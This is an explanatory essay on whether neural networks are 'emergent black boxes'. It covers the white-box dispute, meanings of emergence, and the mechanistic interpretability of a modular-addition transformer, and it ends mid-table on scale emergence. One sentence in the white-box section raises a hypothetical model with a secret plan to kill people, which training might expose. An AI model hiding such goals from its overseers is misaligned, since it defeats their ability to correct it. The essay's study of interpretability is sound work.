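# Are Neural Networks Emergent Black Boxes, and Would "Synthetic Intelligence" Be a Better Name?

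## The claims, and what "black box" and "emergent" can mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. This arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts example by example until the outputs come close to what the developers want. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, have billions of weights and produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another.

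No person wrote a neural network's weights, but it does not follow that no person can understand them. Some writers draw that conclusion and go on to question the name of the field. Steve Hargadon's blog post *Is an Emergent Synthetic Intelligence Already Here?* (22 April 2025) is a short example. He wrote that language models feel intelligent to him, that he does not fully understand what happens inside them "nor, apparently, do those who have created them", and that they show unpredictable abilities which nobody explicitly programmed. After a long discussion with Grok, he proposed the term "emergent synthetic intelligence".

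The reasoning from such observations to a new name has four steps when one writes it out. What follows is a reconstruction:

1. Nobody designed the computations inside a large neural network.
2. Those computations are therefore emergent.
3. Because they are emergent, nobody can explain them.
4. So "artificial" misdescribes the result, and "synthetic" is the better word.

Hargadon does not state the chain in this form. The first two steps are close to his words. He is more careful on the third, reporting a lack of understanding without claiming that understanding is impossible. The fourth goes beyond what he says. He never argues against the word "artificial" itself, and he contrasts his term with "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" because, he says, both take human cognition as the benchmark. Not everyone who prefers "synthetic" needs the first three steps either. The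 philosopher John Haugeland's comparison with synthetic diamonds, for example, does not rely on them. Still, many readers of a post like Hargadon's will infer each step from the one before, and whether those inferences are justified depends on what "designed", "emergent" and "explain" mean.

### What people specify and what training fills in

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges separates the parts of a network that people write down from the part they don't, the finished weights. People write down the architecture, which sets how many weights there are and how the program arranges them into matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and applies them in turn. They also choose the data, the objective, and the training rule. The objective is a formula for scoring the outputs, which for a language model measures how well it predicted the next token. The training rule is nearly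 always some version of gradient descent, which changes the weights a little after each round of scoring. All of these choices exist as code that anyone with access can read.

Gradient descent is easiest to follow in a network with one weight. Let the output be the weight times the input, let the weight start at 0.5, and let the training data hold a single example: for the input 2 the output should be 3. The network's output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it misses the target by 2, and the squared error is 4. The gradient is the slope of that squared error, in other words how fast the error changes as the weight changes. For this network the formula is 2 × input × (output − target), which gives 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. The training rule multiplies the gradient by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

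0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

With the new weight, the output is 2.6 and the squared error falls from 4 to 0.16. A second step moves the weight to 1.46, and further steps bring it closer to 1.5.

A person chose the example, the squared error and the step size, but nobody chose the weight of 1.3, which was calculated from them. With more data, each weight is less directly related to anything a person had in mind. Suppose a second example asks for the output 2 when the input is 1. A weight of 1.5 fits the first example and a weight of 2 fits the second, so no single weight fits both. The total squared error is smallest at 1.6, which fits neither exactly. A large model has billions of weights, which training adjusts together using an enormous body of text, and the best value for each depends on the values of the others. Gyges gives the example of a poem about bees that he asked Claude to write. He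 knows that training produced the matrices and that the matrices produced the poem, but he cannot say how. Each word depends on his request, the words before it, a small random factor and the exact values of the weights.

The first step of the argument needs a qualification, because "nobody designed it" is true of a network's methods but only partly true of its behaviour. After the initial training on text, developers train a model further on examples of a chatbot that answers questions and does not swear at users, and the model comes to behave that way. One reader, commenting on the essay *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, therefore objected that a chatbot's refusals are effectively programmed. The objection is fair as a point about behaviour, since the developers wanted refusals and trained for them. But they did not specify which weights should produce a refusal,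 or through what intermediate steps.

### Three meanings of "black box"

A black box is a system whose outputs people can observe but whose way of producing them is hidden or not understood. The phrase covers at least three situations, each with its own remedy.

In one sense of "black box", the owner withholds access. A company can sell a model's answers and keep the weights on its own servers, so that customers and outside researchers see only the inputs and outputs. Neural networks don't require this secrecy. The company could end it by sharing the weights, and firms keep conventional programs secret in the same way.

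In another sense, a model is a black box when people have its weights but do not understand them. The legal scholar Daria Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, uses the term this way, to mean limited insight into how numbers and operations translate into meaning. *Most People Don’t Realize* describes the same problem. Researchers know the training procedure and the architecture, but not which algorithms a model carries out. On this account, looking at the weights is by default about as informative as watching an encrypted computation without the key. Publishing the weights does not help with this problem, but research might.

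A system can also be opaque because the available explanation does not suit the person who needs it. If researchers traced a bank's refusal of a loan to a group of components in its scoring network, the applicant still would not know what to change before applying again. Some comments under *Most People Don't Realize* concern this gap. One reader described a relative who edits photographs for a living and whose customers do not understand the difference between a picture file and a screenshot of it. To such people, the reader added, a computer, a car or a microwave is a magic box, although engineers can explain all three. This kind of opacity would remain even if research on neural networks succeeded completely.

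Hargadon writes that the makers do not understand their own models. He must mean that people can see the weights but cannot interpret them, because the makers have full access to the models and are the experts.

### The dispute over "white box"

Some researchers reject the label "black box" altogether. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that neural networks are white boxes, because people have "full read-write access to their internals". Nobody can record which of a person's 86 billion neurons are firing at a given moment, or list the strengths of the 100 trillion connections between them. EEG and fMRI scans pick up only coarse traces of brain activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. In an artificial network, every weight is a number in a file. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score on whatever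 criterion the developers have picked, and training uses this gradient to adjust all the weights towards a better score, which nobody can do with the brain of a child or a dog.

Belrose and Quintin Pope repeated the claim later that year in an essay, "AI is easy to control". They added that experimenters can reset a model and rerun a test under identical conditions, which psychologists can never do with people.

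*Most People Don’t Realize* replies that models are black boxes "relative to us", whatever they may be relative to the training algorithm. Gradient descent operates on every weight, but on this view it is strange to call a system transparent because an algorithm can adjust it. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also responds, pointing to a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. It says that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that slow research into what they mean undermines that hope.

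The one-weight network shows a distinction that the two sides overlook, between being able to change a system and being able to explain it. The gradient of −8 gave full information about how to improve the score, by raising the weight to reduce the error, but none about what the weight was for. In a network that small the omission does no harm, because anyone can see what multiplying by 1.5 does. In a model with billions of weights, the gradient is a list of billions of small, exact corrections. A developer can apply them all, watch the model improve and still be unable to say what it now does differently inside. Belrose's evidence concerns the ability to change a system, which is enough for much of her case, because that part is about shaping what models do. Her further claim, that gradient descent would detect a model's secret plan to kill people and almost surely make it less likely, also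 depends on a premise about which solutions training tends to favour.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, proposed that everyone stop using "black box" and "white box", which different fields define differently, and offered two statements that he hoped all sides could accept. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to find a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it did not answer "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can usually find the reason fairly quickly, and the programmers of a conventional operating system can often explain its behaviour in minutes. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can look at all of its weights and internal activity and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do with even a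 mouse's brain. The two statements are compatible. Byrnes made the estimate of decades in December 2023, and later research could shorten it.

### Five meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" has been used in this field since at least 1982, when the physicist John Hopfield published "Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities". The paper describes a network of very simple units that recovers a whole stored pattern when given only part of it. Hopfield called this ability emergent and explained it in the same paper, by showing that the network's activity moves like a ball rolling downhill until it settles at a stored pattern.

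Writers on artificial intelligence now use "emergent" for at least five different things.

**Undesigned.** *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), by the philosopher David Chalmers, includes notes from 1990 in which he tried out a series of definitions. Under the broadest one he was content with, emergence occurs when people design a system on certain principles and it turns out to have interesting properties that were not among their goals. One of his examples, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, though the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. He also contrasted neural networks with programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, where "you only get out what you put in". Under this definition, whether a property is emergent depends on whose goals one counts and how one describes them, as Chalmers noted in the case of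 evolution. A language model's skill at predicting text is not emergent in this sense, because it was the goal of training, but the method the model uses to predict was not part of anyone's goal.

**Scale emergence** is the appearance in larger models of an ability that smaller ones lack, when nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This is a claim about forecasting across a series of models, not about any single network's inner workings. Whether such jumps are real is disputed, and Belrose cited a re-analysis in which they turn out to be gradual under a suitable measure.

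Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives the most exact of the definitions. It applies to a system made of small parts, with a rule for how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is **weakly emergent** if it follows from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, "but only by simulation". To find out whether the property appears, one has to apply the rule repeatedly.

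Bedau illustrated this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every tick a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some patterns are easy to foresee. The "glider", a group of five living cells, repeats its shape every four ticks and each time ends up one cell further along the diagonal, so after 400 ticks in open space it will have moved 100 cells. The "R pentomino", also five cells, behaves quite differently. It boils outward in a disorderly way and throws off gliders, and when Bedau asked whether it would grow for ever, the only known way to answer was to let the game run. (It does not: the pattern settles down after 1,103 ticks.)

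Bedau meant his definition of weak emergence to depend on what derivations exist, regardless of what people know. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate the system. Chalmers uses the same term more loosely, for truths that are *unexpected* given the low-level rules. A glider is weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition because nobody would guess it from the rules, but it fails Bedau's test because anyone who has watched one cycle can work out the rest without further simulation.

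Bedau's version of emergence makes it hard to argue that a trained network is mysterious because it is emergent. A model's answers to some class of questions are weakly emergent in his sense if they can be worked out only by running the model. If researchers later find a short rule that gives the same answers without running it, the answers were never weakly emergent. One must therefore already know that no such rule exists before calling the answers weakly emergent, so the label cannot be a reason to expect that there is none.

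In **coarse-grained emergence**, a few higher-level quantities predict what a system will do, and the microscopic details can be ignored. A glider's position and direction, for example, are enough to predict where it will be without tracking the cells. Bedau observed that interesting large-scale states usually average over the small-scale ones and so compress information about them. The physicist Philip Anderson had argued more generally in "More Is Different" (1972) that even if everything obeys the fundamental laws of physics, nobody could reconstruct chemistry or biology from those laws, because each level of complexity needs its own concepts. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, as well as Vladimír Havlík, have since applied this tradition to language models. "Emergent" in this sense is close to the opposite of "inexplicable", because finding coarse-grained emergence in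 a network means finding a simple explanation of what the network does.

Chalmers calls a phenomenon **strongly emergent** if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the low-level facts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, and that it would require new fundamental laws of nature. Bedau criticized a related account, in which the whole affects its parts through a causal power that does not come from them. He found the idea "uncomfortably like magic" and could see no flourishing science that used it.

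The computations of a neural network are not strongly emergent. Anyone who has the program, the weights, the input and any random numbers the program draws can derive every output by doing the arithmetic. Kim makes this argument by noting that each layer applies fixed mathematical operations to its inputs and passes the results to the next layer, so the lower-level steps fully determine the higher-level result. She concludes that a network's capacity to predict is only weakly emergent and that talk of a personality or will arising inside it is as odd as personifying crystal growth. Her argument rules out strong emergence for the outputs, but it does not establish weak emergence in Bedau's sense. For that, she would also have to show that the behaviour can be derived only by simulation.

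### What does not follow from "nobody designed it"

Distinguishing these meanings greatly weakens the second and third steps of the argument. The second step only restates the first if "emergent" means undesigned, and it needs further evidence if the word means anything stronger.

The one-weight network shows that a trained value can be predictable and explainable even though nobody specified it. Nobody chose the weight's value of 1.3 after the first step or 1.46 after the second, but both could be predicted before training began. After *n* steps the weight is exactly 1.5 − 0.2ⁿ, so its value after the thousandth step can be calculated without simulating the 999 before it. The weight approaches 1.5 because that is the only number that gives 3 when multiplied by 2.

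Conversely, designing the parts of a system doesn't guarantee that you can foresee what the whole will do. Conway designed the Game of Life, including its single rule, and the R pentomino is a starting pattern anyone can draw in a second, yet how the pattern developed came as a surprise.

A network with one weight is a counterexample to the claim that being undesigned *entails* being unpredictable or unexplainable. It doesn't show how often the three go together in practice, in language models or elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Most People Don't Realize* sorted human products into two groups. The first contains bridges, aeroplanes and conventional software, because someone can readily explain why they behave as they do. The second contains bred varieties of plants, most medicines and trained networks. Breeders did not design a wheat plant's genes, and few of them could explain in detail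 how the plant grows, but farmers know fairly well what will come up in the field.

Another reader made the same point about language models. He suggested that understanding one may mean reducing a dense web of causes to a sparse one, with a few parts whose labels a person can read. By that standard people don't understand the weather or rocket exhaust either, yet they can forecast the weather and use the exhaust to steer. He also made predictions about language models that don't require looking inside them, such as that any model good at chess will have had plenty of chess in its training data. Someone replied that "about as unpredictable as weather" is very different from having "no idea how the AI works". The comparison with weather is limited because forecasters have equations with physical meaning and long records of the same atmosphere, while developers replace their models every few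 months.

A defender of the third step could appeal to Gyges's prediction that, as systems improve, explanation may become impossible in some cases. This is a better argument than the absence of a designer. If training has left nothing wasted in a network, no account of its behaviour is shorter than the network itself, and no person can hold billions of numbers in mind. This would be a serious obstacle, but it would come from complexity, so a hand-written program of the same size and density would be just as hard to explain. A short, accurate account of how a large network does a task would count against the prediction for that task.

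Gyges's view is also more compatible with Kim's than it first appears, because they mean different things by "explanation". Kim holds that one can explain a network's behaviour exhaustively through its lower-level operations, while Gyges holds that most of it has no explanation anyone can give. A record of every multiplication explains an output in the sense that it leaves nothing out. Bedau had already remarked of simulations that such derivations can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey, and that they can hide simpler explanations at a higher level. People who ask how a model did something usually want one of those simpler explanations, and whether one exists depends on the particular behaviour.

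Four questions separate what the word "emergent" runs together, and they apply to any trained network:

- **Did anyone design the computation?** To have chosen the task, the data or the desired conduct is not enough. The question is whether a person specified the method.
- **Did anyone predict it?** A prediction has to come before the result, and it may concern the behaviour even where nobody foresaw the mechanism.
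- **Can researchers read it?** They can if they are able to say which steps lead from input to output, and if the output changes as they expect when they alter one of those steps inside the network.
- **Does a description simpler than the full list of weights predict what the network does?** Such a description may refer to the network's inner steps, as a short formula for its method would, or only to broad tendencies in its behaviour. It has to hold for inputs that its authors had not already examined.

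## A small network that learned its own method for modular addition

In the best-known case where researchers worked out the method a network had learned, the network did only modular addition. It added two whole numbers and kept the remainder after division by 113. People do the same kind of addition when they work out times on a 12-hour clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on such sums and then worked backwards from the weights to the method.

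The main network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, but with only one layer. Its input is three tokens: the numbers *a* and *b* and an equals sign. An embedding table turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which carry information between token positions, combine the lists for *a* and *b*. The result passes through 512 neurons, simple units that each compute a weighted total of their inputs and output that total, or zero if it is negative. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. A network with these dimensions has roughly 227,000 weights.

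There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error.

### Grokking

The network soon got every training sum right but still did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. Its results barely changed for thousands of epochs, until its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported such late jumps in 2022, and researchers call them **grokking**. The jump happens during the training of one network, not as networks get larger, so it is not scale emergence.

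Grokking depends on the training conditions. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% of the sums or more, the network generalised without the delay. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalised by epoch 40,000. Without weight decay or some other pressure against complicated solutions, it never generalised. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used sums modulo 97, likewise found that the delay occurs only when the training share is small, 20% in that study.

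### The learned method, step by step

The network places the numbers on a circle. If *p* is the modulus, the number *n* is at an angle of *n* × 360°/*p*, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so a sum of *p* or more lands on its remainder after division by *p*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, on which numbers lie along a straight line and don't wrap around.

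The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency *k*. On the circle with frequency *k*, consecutive numbers are *k* steps apart instead of one. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the angle in radians between consecutive numbers, the method runs as follows:

1. The embedding table turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for *b*.
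2. The attention heads and neurons combine these coordinates into those of the sum, in accordance with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. The output weights compare the sum with each candidate answer *c*:
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)
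4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies, and the total is the score of *c*.

A cosine is at most 1, and this one equals 1 only when *a*+*b*−*c* is a multiple of *p*, which means *c* is the right answer.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With *k* = 1 each step is about 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, and that is where 2 sits. In coordinates, the first identity gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223, the cosine of 102.9°. The scores of all seven candidates are:

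| Candidate *c* | Score with *k* = 1 | Score with *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| **2** | **1.000** | **1.000** | **2.000** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With one frequency, 2 already scores highest, but its neighbours 1 and 3 are only 0.377 behind. Adding the second frequency widens the gap to about 1.6, because the candidates close to the right answer on one circle are further from it on the other. A trained network computes these cosines only approximately, so if the gap were narrow, a small error could make a wrong answer score highest.

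With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answers score much closer to the right one. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. In Nanda and colleagues' network, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total for the two frequencies is close to 0, while the right answer's total is 2. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but its score is negative at a third frequency, 52.

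### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues found the method using a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For a list of 113 numbers, there are 56 frequencies to consider. Random weights would contain a bit of each, but the network's embedding table had appreciable amounts of only six. Later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a single frequency closely. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 4 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's about 1.4 million scores (113 for each of the 12,769 sums).

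A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They measured its loss, a number that is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answer. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions through which the output weights read the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

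They also replaced the 433 neurons with the formulas that were supposed to describe them. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, though not the same set as the first network. The deletions affected these networks in the same way.

### What changed before the jump

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, and it measures how well the new method would do alone. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when only the key frequencies are removed. A network that has only memorised its sums should hardly need those frequencies, so a rising excluded loss means the network is relying on them more.

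Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test sums, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to the new method on sums it already got right, while the remains of memorisation still interfered with its results on unseen sums. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed those remains, and the test loss finally dropped. Nanda and colleagues attribute this order to weight decay, which favours the trigonometric method once it exists because that method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does.

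*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) supports this picture of gradual change. In the small transformers it examines, grokking recodes an existing circuit spread across the network. The evidence rules out both a sudden switch from one module to another and a law that holds for all architectures.

The smooth measures did not forecast the jump. Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by looking at the finished network, and they wrote that they could not tell in advance when the jump would come. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The review does report one case of successful prediction, by Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. From this they predicted,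 and then observed, that a network that had grokked could lose the ability if trained further on less data, and that some networks would jump late to only partial accuracy.

### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

Later in 2023, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the task has more than one solution. It named the method above the **Clock** and described a second one, the **Pizza**. Using *p* = 59, the paper compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention was constant, giving *a* and *b* equal weight.

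The Pizza method also places the numbers on circles, but instead of adding the angles it takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or which thin slice around it, the midpoint falls in. This suits a network with constant attention, because the Clock has to multiply coordinates together, whereas the Pizza needs only averages and absolute values. The score of a candidate is

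|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. The second is the Clock's score. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the pairs (5, 4) and (6, 3) both have the answer 2, and the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for both pairs. The Pizza gives it 0.901 for (5, 4), but only 0.223 for (6, 3), which lie nearly opposite each other. The correct answer's lead over the next-highest scores drops from 0.34 to 0.08. A second circle helps here too, since 6 and 3 are next to each other at *k* = 2.

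Zhong and colleagues confirmed this weakness by cutting circles out of their networks. With one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right and failed at particular values of *a*−*b*, as the formula implies. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the standard network got every sum right. When they gradually turned the attention up from constant to normal, they found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock, which came later in wider networks.

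Zhong and colleagues also found that only 34.31% of their one-layer networks met their strict standard for arranging the numbers in circles, which limits the whole account. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was about 6% to 12%. In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. The researchers left the methods of those networks for later study.

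Their distinction between Clock and Pizza has not held up entirely. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the neurons' inputs in one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs for a given frequency formed the flat disc that midpoints produce. They concluded that the two kinds of network run the same algorithm and that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They build on work by McCracken and colleagues from the same year, which describes all the known solutions as approximations to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its positions on several cycles.

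A network's output scores can nevertheless look like a Clock's. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a constant-attention network, which should be a Pizza, and found that the Clock formula fitted its scores better (an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, against 0.86 for the Pizza formula). The neurons carried a second, weaker wave at double the main frequency, which made up for the Pizza's trouble with opposite pairs. Such fits need caution, because in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) a Clock-type formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores built to follow the Pizza method exactly, and a Pizza-type formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial Clock scores.

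This weakens part of the case for the original explanation. Nanda and colleagues' deletions show that their network depends on a few waves, but a Pizza network does too, so similar deletions should make it fail as well. The evidence for the circles and the scoring by cosines is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how the network combines *a* and *b* in step 2.

Newer work has found the waves in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that does modular addition on pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines modular *multiplication*, where an earlier study had found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. A pattern appears when the numbers are put in a different order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is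 a power of 3. For example, 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, and 3⁴ leaves 4. To multiply 5 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 9, then subtract a full cycle of 6, which leaves 3³, or 6. The network adds exponents on a circle in this way. It had looked unreadable because researchers analysed it in the wrong coordinates, and they might never have thought of the right ones for a less familiar task.

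Researchers have also disagreed about how networks combine other mathematical objects. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the trigonometric method extends to every group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of reordering five objects. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argues instead that networks that combine reorderings of five or six objects sort them into blocks called cosets, such as all the reorderings that move a given object to a given place. The paper concludes that researchers should treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

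### From explanation to proof

One demanding test of an explanation is to derive a guarantee about the network's accuracy from it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which cases do not need separate checks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

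The networks work by giving far more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever receives the most attention. Their true accuracy averaged 99.92%. A proof that used part of this explanation guaranteed 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than testing every input. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed even fewer operations, but the better ones guaranteed only about 61% to 70%. The guarantees weakened because parts of the network looked like noise. A proof has to allow for unexplained errors combining in the worst possible way, and Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors grow quickly from one component to the next, even when the actual errors are small.

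Yip and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition and addressed a gap in the 2023 explanation. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. For constant-attention networks, Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area is proportional to cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). Using only the weights, they proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the relative error of this approximation, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, as the explanation requires.

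### The four questions

Nobody designed the method. The researchers supplied the sums, the architecture and the weight decay, but they didn't build circles or cosines into any of them. The architecture seems to influence which variant a network learns, though. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights of a simple two-layer network determine its frequencies.

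No one predicted this network's method or when its jump would happen, either. Varma and colleagues later made predictions about the conditions for grokking, but not about the mechanism.

Researchers understand how the network works, though some doubt remains about step 2. They identified the steps, and when they altered them, the output changed as expected. The network fits Hargadon's observation that abilities appear which nobody programmed, but it is no longer a black box to people who have its weights.

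The network also has a much simpler description than its 227,000 weights. Five cosines, each multiplied by a fitted number, predict its scores so well that replacing the scores with these predictions reduces the test loss. This is coarse-grained emergence, and it rules out weak emergence in Bedau's sense, because anyone can work out the answers without simulating the network. The description has not been tested in quite the way a larger system would require, because the researchers could examine all 12,769 possible inputs. The nearest thing to an unseen case is a newly trained network.

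Like the one-weight network, this one is undesigned but explainable, though its method was far harder to find. It is weak evidence about large models, which differ from it in more than size. Modular addition has one right answer for every input and a centuries-old mathematical theory, which let the researchers recognise a trigonometric identity in the network. Nobody has a comparable theory of writing a good letter, or can list every possible request for one. A language model that adds two numbers also uses weights that serve many other tasks, whereas this network had a single circuit to find. The explanation also took a lot of manual work, and specialists were still revising it in 2025, even though Yip and colleagues could train the networks in about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

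Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that if small networks trained on the same sums learn unrelated methods, a language model might contain many separate circuits for one task, and researchers would have little hope of applying what they learn from one network to another. They found that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same method, which makes that prospect less likely, at least for the networks they studied.

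Nanda and colleagues said it was unclear whether their approach would scale, or whether all the sophisticated behaviour of large models has an explanation that people can understand. They thought it fairly plausible that researchers would recover only fragments of a large model's mechanisms and interpret them by analogy with small models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had already done this in 2022 with the attention heads that let language models continue a repeated sequence.

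## Abilities that appear as language models grow

The network that learned modular addition had one size and one task. Developers usually build language models in families, training much the same architecture at several sizes. Across a family, the loss on ordinary text falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computation. These curves, which researchers call scaling laws, span a more than ten-million-fold range of scale.

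Scores on particular tasks are less orderly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected published cases in which small models did no better than chance at a task and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", which is the idea behind scale emergence. The models they discussed, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, have since been superseded, but much of the later argument is about the graphs of their results.

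### Where scores left chance level

In one test, models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones. GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. GPT-3's score rose at 13 billion weights, after about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training, and LaMDA's rose only at 68 billion weights and 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including law, history and mathematics, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

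Models needed the most scale to beat chance on the Word in Context test, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 could not do it even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. A larger model, PaLM, beat chance without such a change, at 540 billion weights and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

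The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be the reason. Training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only those with at least 68 billion weights. Another group soon got similar results with 11 billion, and OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion that people rated higher than much larger models.

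### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these models improved gradually and that the scoring produced the jumps.

Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long, and that a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring an answer counts only if all ten tokens are right. The expected score is therefore the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power:

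| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match rate | Expected wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers expected in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
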